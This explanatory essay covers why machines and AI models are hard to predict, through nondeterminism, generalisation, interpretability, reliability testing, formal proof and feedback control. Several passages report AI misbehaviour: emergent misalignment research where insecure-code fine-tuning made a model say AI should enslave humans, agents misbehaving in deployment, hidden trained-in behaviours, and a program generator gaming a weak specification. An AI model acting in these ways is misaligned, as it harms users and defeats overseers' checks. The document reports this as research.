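Much of the variation in a language model's output comes from state. The model usually retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it resends the whole conversation each time, often with stored notes about the user and instructions the user never sees. A user who looks only at the latest message is therefore dealing with one of von Foerster's non-trivial machines, in which the same input can produce different outputs.

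The state is larger still for an AI agent, which uses a language model to choose actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this state as the user's goal, the conversation, stored or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world, including files, databases and the clock. Each action changes part of the state, and the next choice depends on the changed state. The same complaint from the same customer can lead to a different refund decision a day later because the order database has changed.

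Part of the state is easy to overlook. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of identical models on different types of graphics processor (GPU), the chips that run most large networks. For one model, as many as 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different answers on different chips. That model's standard template inserts the current date into its hidden instructions, and some of the tests had run past midnight. The disagreement disappeared when they fixed the date.

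Developers also add randomness deliberately. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the *temperature*. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 88 and 12 per cent. The program then draws a token with these probabilities, using a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the output is therefore a deterministic function of the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the generator's state and the exact way the hardware does the arithmetic. An outsider who doesn't know the generator's state can only give the probability of each token.

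At temperature zero the program skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, answers to the same prompt often vary between runs because of rounding.

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers to a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) added eight numbers whose correct total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

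Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that rounding in a language model's calculations varies between runs mostly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When there are only a few requests, the server may split each long sum into pieces to keep all its processors busy. With more requests, it may split the sums differently, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The company argues that a common explanation, that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its many processors happen to finish, is mostly wrong for language models. It multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

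A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers, so it is deterministic in the same sense as the lamp. A user sees variation because the answers also depend on other people's requests, which the user doesn't know.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged in a sentence about where Feynman was born, which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

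The hardware a model runs on can also change its answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always taking the highest-scoring token. They tested all 12 combinations of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. With BF16, a common number format that keeps between two and three significant digits, one small reasoning model's answers varied across these arrangements for more than 90 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics set. With FP32, which keeps about seven digits, the share fell to 2.2 per cent.

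These differences begin at near-ties between possible next words. In one of their examples, two runs were identical until the next word could be "know" or "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. The other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so it chose "have", and every later word was computed from a different text. Turing trusted discrete-state machines because small errors die out in them. That holds at most steps, because choosing a whole token removes any rounding error too small to change the choice. At a near-tie, the same mechanism turns a tiny error into a different word.

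A model's wording can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. On MATH500, the model's wording changed on nearly every problem across the 12 arrangements, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point. The standard deviation was about nine points on AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems, where a single answer changes accuracy by more than three points.

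Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so usually slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab's test of a smaller model took 26 seconds without its method and 42 seconds with the improved version of that method. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team later reduced the extra time to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request for a reproducible answer cut the speed for every user in the batch by 56 per cent. Cooper and colleagues got the main calculations to match to the last bit on three generations of GPU, but their method does not cover every part of the model.

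### Behaviour outside the training examples

If engineers fix the state, the random draws and the arithmetic, a language model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. But they can't test every possible prompt in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a text of 20 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^94 possible versions. Engineers therefore have to rely on the network to *generalise*, meaning to apply what it learned from its training examples to new cases.

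*Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues (2025), describes the best-known surprise of this kind. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which requests for code were answered with code that contained security holes, without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers were hostile or dangerous, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

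Reading the training code would not have revealed this. In a second version of the experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user said it was for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not misbehave elsewhere. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the real results as highly surprising.

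In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sports. It appeared in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI also produced it and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it.

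*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models neuron by neuron before and after this kind of training, and found that further training reuses functions the neurons already had. This suggests an explanation, though an unproven one. A model trained on text from across the internet already contains the functions it needs to write like a malicious character. Strengthening those functions may reduce the training error more easily than learning a habit specific to code, much as the cow detector relied on grass.

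Training can also have a narrower effect than intended. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how well safety training carries over to new situations. They tested for misbehaviour that older Claude models had shown in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, which looks much less like the test, cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

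Alignment training aims to give a model the values and conduct its developers want. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) still describes it as often generalising poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests already measured these problems, so the agents and researchers knew what to look for, whereas Betley's team found a problem that nobody had been testing for.

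Bad habits spread further than expected in one experiment, and good habits spread less far than expected in another. Researchers learned this by training a model in each case and observing its behavior. Deployed agents also do things their developers did not intend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

### Forecasting averages and individual tasks

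Developers can accurately forecast some things about a network before they train it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that some of the company's future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently more capable, and that they began to make this idea precise in 2019. Their work led to the *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's average error to the resources used to train it.

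The usual measure of error is the *loss*. For each token in a sample of text, it takes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and then averages these values. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss, L, falls with the amount of computation, C, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

By this formula, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and a million times as much halves it. The pattern held over a more than millionfold range. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used this kind of pattern to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

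The loss is predictable for much the same reason that the pressure of a gas is. It is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so the oddities of individual cases mostly cancel out. The averaging also makes the loss a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model gets so much worse at predicting one token in a million that −ln p for that token rises by 5, the loss rises by only 0.000005.

A smooth fall in average error can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a model must get 20 tokens in a row right to complete a task. If it gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per token it completes the task 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*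 that many of the abilities said to appear suddenly in larger models come from measuring success in this all-or-nothing way. Someone who knew the success rate per token could have predicted them. But trends can also reverse, as on one task in OpenAI's report where larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 did well.

More recent work tries to predict success on individual tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time a skilled person needs for a task is a good predictor of whether a model will complete it. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rated thousands of test questions on 18 scales, such as how much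 reasoning or specialist knowledge they required, and used the ratings to predict which questions a given model would get right. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported an accuracy of about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o.

That figure should be compared with a simple baseline, because if a model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80 per cent of the time. Even so, these methods let people decide which jobs to give a model without understanding its weights, as Turing's teacher might have done. But they predict only whether the model will succeed. An employer might also want to know what it will do when it fails, since a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and a deleted database both count as one failure.

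### How much researchers can read inside a network

*Interpretability* is the attempt to reduce opacity by working out what the parts of a network do. In 2023, individual neurons looked like a poor place to start. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

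The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first. Because progress was slow, some changed their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards more immediate safety problems.

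Some researchers have since returned to the older approach. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few of its own neurons as features extracted by a second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to establish the earlier view, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Under the new explanation, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review).

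Cammarata split each neuron's behaviour into two halves, one for positive outputs and one for negative, and examined them separately. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures of jobs had developed step by step. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

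In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated but adds the name "John" in each case, both for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, so many of them have to be changed to make the model get the fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

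Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

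Larger models combine more neurons to process each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off all but the strongest 8 per cent or so of the neurons they were testing in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They reported this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so someone trying to follow its calculation would have far more to read.

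Even a complete list of labels might not be enough to predict a network. Each cell in Wolfram's Rule 30 is easy to understand, but the only known way to find out what a row of cells will do is to run it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) judges Goodfire's results against the original purposes of interpretability research, including finding harmful behaviours before they appear in use. Explanations of neurons that hold on familiar text may not hold for the unusual prompts that matter most.

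Partial understanding already has uses. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by what they respond to and what they contribute could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a program trained for the job. These neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous knowledge about computer security. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, which tests of the models' answers alone could have missed.

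Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now spends more time on work of this kind. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. The team also investigates, usually afterward, what was happening inside a model when it did something its developers did not want.

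## What testing and mathematical proof can guarantee

Long before neural networks, people trusted machines they did not understand, mostly because the machines had worked so far. The assurance such a record gives can be calculated, and it is surprisingly small for the machines that matter most. A mathematical proof can cover far more cases than any test, but only if somebody has written down exactly what the machine should do.

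### How long a test has to last

If a machine fails at random at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt).

Engineers who build flight controls typically want any failure that could bring down an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion hours, so λ must be below 10^−9. To claim this with 95 per cent confidence, they need a test so long that a machine with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

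e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10^−9 that is about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^−5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10^−7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^−9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

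A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each carrying passengers for 3,000 hours a year with the new software, would need a century to complete the last of these tests. A single failure would raise the total from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Engineers would also want to correct the fault, and the hours already flown would then have tested an earlier version of the program.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that nobody can measure whether software is reliable enough for such uses. Assuming a constant failure rate doesn't weaken their case, because a rate that changed during a flight would take even more testing to establish.

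They also considered a shortcut, extrapolating from the way a program improves as its developers remove bugs. In one earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers corrected it. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for a 10-hour flight after 23 corrections, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

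Testing can do much better when the software is small or rarely has to act. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a program whose input consists of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes 2^27 possible inputs, or about 134 million. Ashmore's automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could try every input in under four hours. Testers would then need no statistics, provided that the program has no memory of earlier inputs and they can tell right answers from wrong ones. With a fourth 8-bit number, the tests would take 39 days, and with a fifth, 27 years.

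Ashmore also considers software that shuts a plant down in an emergency. The relevant measure is the chance that the software fails each time the plant needs it, and 4.61 million successful tests support a failure rate of no more than one in a million with 99 per cent confidence. A computer can run that many tests in an afternoon. This approach doesn't work for flight controls, because they handle ten or more inputs every second throughout a flight.

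### Do separately written programs fail together?

Even when several computers vote on every command, a fault in a program they all share will affect all of them. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which each computer runs a different program written by a separate team from the same specification.

Testing three programs separately can show that a majority vote among them is highly reliable only if the programs fail independently. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more programs will be wrong together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run per second, that is a failure rate of about 10^−8 per hour, which is too low to establish by testing the whole system. Engineers would only have to test each program to one in a million. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failures are not independent,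 the rate could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. The researchers gave students at two American universities the specification for a small anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

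Individually, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of such inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Students who had never met found the same parts of the problem hard and made some of the same subtle mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can be arranged when checking whether they lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

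The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the student programmers' methods casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which only two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical.

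Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics had published no test of independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics did test it, on 20 programs developed in much the way the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent.

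The critics may have been right that students make more mistakes than professionals. Shape of Code notes that later studies found lower error rates. A higher error rate makes programs fail more often, but the dispute was over whether they fail together.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of about 700 in the million tests for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. I estimate from the published failure counts that a group of three would have failed about once if the programs had failed independently.

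*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The AI systems wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. At least two failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language made little difference. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous, although Knight and Leveson had thought it free of ambiguity. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. By the arithmetic above, a million tests without a failure support a failure rate of about three in a million, which is far above 10^−9.

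A longer experiment would not show whether the best programs fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures were independent, the programs would almost never fail together. If a shared fault made them fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

### Conditions that the tests left out

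All these calculations assume that the machine will meet the same mix of situations in use as in testing. Self-driving cars have made mistakes when that mix changed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the state's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in every city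 where it offered them.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. If the cars meet a closed lane once every 100,000 miles and mishandle one in ten, they will make 270 mistakes in 270 million miles, and none of these will affect the injury statistics unless someone is hurt. The record is good evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars have mostly driven. It is weaker evidence about deaths, since only a little over one person dies per 100 million miles of American traffic, and it is almost no evidence about how a car will respond to an unfamiliar arrangement of cones.

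A new condition can also affect every copy of a machine at once. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and three other government bodies, describes a flight of twelve F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan in 2007. As they crossed the International Date Line, where their longitude jumped from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, an on-board computer crashed, and the planes lost critical navigation, fuel and communication systems. More test flights over the American mainland would have added to the failure-free hours without producing that jump.

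Attackers are worse than new conditions because they look for inputs that ordinary use almost never produces, such as the telephone's sixteenth digit. The failure rate λ then depends on what the attacker knows and wants, so it has no fixed value. CISA cites a US government finding that testers routinely discovered serious security weaknesses in weapons under development, and that the Defense Department probably knew of only a fraction of them.

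### What a proof covers

A proof can deal with every input at once, including the ones an attacker would choose. Here is a program that divides one whole number, a, by another, b:

1. Set q to 0 and r to a.
2. As long as r is at least b, subtract b from r and add 1 to q.
3. Print q as the result and r as the remainder.

For 17 divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3, so the program prints 3, remainder 2. A tester could never try every pair of numbers. A proof can instead use the equation a = q × b + r, which is true at the start, when q is 0 and r equals a. Each pass through step 2 adds b to q × b and subtracts b from r, so the equation stays true. When the program stops, r is less than b and not negative, so it is the remainder. The program must stop because r gets smaller on every pass.

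This argument covers infinitely many inputs, but it holds only if b is greater than zero. If b is 0, subtracting it changes nothing and the program runs forever. The argument also requires that no other program change r in the meantime, the way the two bank deposits changed each other's balance.

*Formal verification* applies the same kind of reasoning to real software, with a computer checking every step of the proof. This can succeed for particular programs despite Rice's theorem. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. *PROMISE* (2026) describes the seL4 proof as the first computer-checked proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof connects a mathematical description of what the kernel should do to its code, which is written in the language C. According to *Neuro-Symbolic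 Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof also rules out crashes and operations whose result C leaves undefined, such as the telephone writing its sixteenth digit over the memory next to it.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the kernel, reported in 2009 that the proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years, including the time to build the tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two. They also had to assume that the hardware worked as documented, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that some 600 lines of lower-level code and the start-up routine were right. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there.

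In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one. One of them, CompCert, has a mathematical proof of correctness for its main stages. The researchers found bugs in its unproved parts but none in the proved stages, after about six years of processor time. Testing can't establish that a proved program is perfect, but this result is what one would expect if the proof were sound.

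### State that the proof left out

A proof is about a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine always has more state than the model. In January 2018 researchers disclosed *Spectre*, a family of weaknesses in most modern processors. These processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If a program has to check whether someone may read a piece of data, the processor may begin reading before the check finishes. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and its main memory and working values are as they would have been without the guess.

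The processor's *cache*, a small, fast store of recently used data, can retain traces that depend on secret data the processor should never have read. Another program can't look into the cache, but it can work out the secret piece by piece by timing its own later reads.

Most proofs about software at the time used models that included memory and the processor's working values but not the cache or the time each step takes. In such a model, a machine that has made a wrong guess is in the same state as one that has not. The two states are also equivalent under Saranakomana's test if the only outputs are the numbers a program prints, but not if the time the program takes also counts as an output.

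The seL4 team proved that the kernel, when correctly set up, stops programs from passing information to each other, but said that the proof did not cover leaks through timing. Spectre uses such leaks, so it did not show that any step of the proof was wrong. Researchers have since built models that include caches and the processor's guesses about which instructions to run next, which makes the proofs harder. Even these models leave out physical effects such as the power a chip draws, which attackers have also used.

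### Proofs by machine

For a long time, engineers proved little software correct, mainly because proofs took so much work. AI is changing that quickly, most visibly in mathematics. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts overstate this progress, since AI systems tend to write long proofs. Mathematicians trimmed an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

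Researchers are also trying to use AI to write proofs about software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* gives an example from seL4 in which two language models identified the setting and tried some relevant methods, but neither found a valid proof. To address this, the paper has a model propose one step at a time. Isabelle, the program that checks seL4's proofs, carries out each step, and other tools discard unproductive ones. *PROMISE* uses 223 theorems from seL4 as a test and counts a theorem as proved only if Isabelle accepts the proof and can still rebuild the whole collection that contains it.

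Neither approach requires anyone to predict what the language model will write. Isabelle rejects wrong suggestions, so they only waste time. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes a few seconds.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most striking case so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to get through it. The Lean community declared it correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*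 (2026) sets out four reasons:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people had processed the 17 million lines without errors and obtained the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the file is exactly the one in the library.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

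*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude did not add any assumptions of its own.

Using several checkers is a form of N-version programming, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the checkers might share a mistake. Earlier in 2026, a bug that could let through a false proof had turned up in Lean's main checker. But every checker had to accept the proof, not just a majority, so a false proof would have needed a fault in all of them at once. Two of the checkers also come with a proof that they cannot accept a false result, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

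### Writing down what to prove

A proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a properly formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

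That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. Xena reports that of 290 results OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked it could easily have assumed so.

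The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century and the Lean version is short. Other statements are much longer. For example, a recent computer-checked classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry meant to help with this problem. Someone has to establish that the formal statement in each entry matches what its authors claim to have proved.

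Software is even harder to specify. Suppose a program for sorting names is required only to output names in alphabetical order. A program that always prints an empty list meets that specification, and an AI system that generates programs until one passes the check may well produce this one first. To rule it out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

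For many machines, nobody knows how to write the specification. To prove that a Waymo car never enters a closed lane, engineers would have to define a closed lane in terms of camera images and laser measurements, for every arrangement of cones, barriers and police cars. They train a neural network to recognise closed lanes because they can't write that definition, and without it they can't prove the network correct. Some narrower requirements, such as a maximum speed, are easy to state, and a small program can enforce them while the car is driving.

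### The software understanding gap

Most software has neither a complete specification nor a proof of correctness. CISA and its partners concluded in January 2025 that manufacturers build software much faster than anyone can understand it, and they blamed decades of heavier investment in producing software than in analyzing it. They want operators of power grids, weapons and other critical systems to be able to reliably determine what a program will do under normal, abnormal and hostile conditions before they put it into service.

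The report says the gap is growing and supports this with a list of failures and attacks, including the F-22 flight and the 2003 blackout. Such a list cannot show growth, and the report does not measure the gap itself. The claim is still plausible, because a company that writes software twice as fast still needs as many hours to test each new version. Butera and Lai, in *Tackling the National Gap in Software Understanding*, ask manufacturers to design software so that outsiders can analyse the finished product as well as its source code.

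NASA depends on software that is hard to repair after launch. Its *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) describes formal methods and advanced analysis as "essential, not optional", and calls for AI-assisted verification and closer examination of software the agency buys.

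## When an unpredictable machine can still be controlled

People use testing and proof to try to establish beforehand what a machine will do. They can often manage without that knowledge if they can correct the machine while it runs.

People can sometimes predict an event precisely without being able to control it. Astronomers know to within seconds when the Moon's shadow will reach southern Spain on 2 August 2027, but nobody can delay it. A thermostat, by contrast, holds a room near 20 degrees without a weather forecast or any information about how many people will come in or who will leave a window open. It turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. Engineers call this *feedback*, which means choosing the next input from a measurement of what the machine has just done.

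### What a push can reach and a measurement can reveal

Feedback needs inputs that affect the right parts of the machine's state and measurements that reveal those parts. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave exact tests for both. In Kalman's earlier definition, quoted by Gilbert (1963), a system is *controllable* if inputs can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. It is *observable* if its state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs over some finite time.

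Consider a cart on a frictionless track. Its state consists of its position p and its speed v. Every second the cart moves by its speed, and a push u changes the speed:

new p = p + v

new v = v + u

Engineers write both lines as one rule, new x = Ax + Bu, where x is the pair [p, v], A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = [0, 1]. The rows of A give the new position as p + v and the new speed as v, before the push is added. B adds the push to the speed only.

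Pushes can put the cart anywhere, even though none acts on its position directly. Kalman's test shows this by comparing B, the immediate effect of a push, with AB, the effect of the same push a second later. For the cart, B is [0, 1] and AB is [1, 1]. Neither is a multiple of the other, so some combination of the two produces any desired change in position and speed. For a system with n state variables, the test uses the columns of B, AB, and so on up to A^(n−1)B, and the system is controllable if n of these columns are linearly independent.

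An operator can bring a cart from rest at position 0 to position a with speed b by pushing it by a and then by b − a. For example, to stop the cart 10 metres along the track, the operator pushes by 10 and then by −10.

Passing the test guarantees less control than the word "controllable" suggests. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* distinguishes reaching a state from staying in it. The operator can make the cart pass the 10-metre mark at a speed of 3, but can't keep it there at that speed. The test also sets no limit on the size of a push, so a cart that passes may need an impossibly strong motor.

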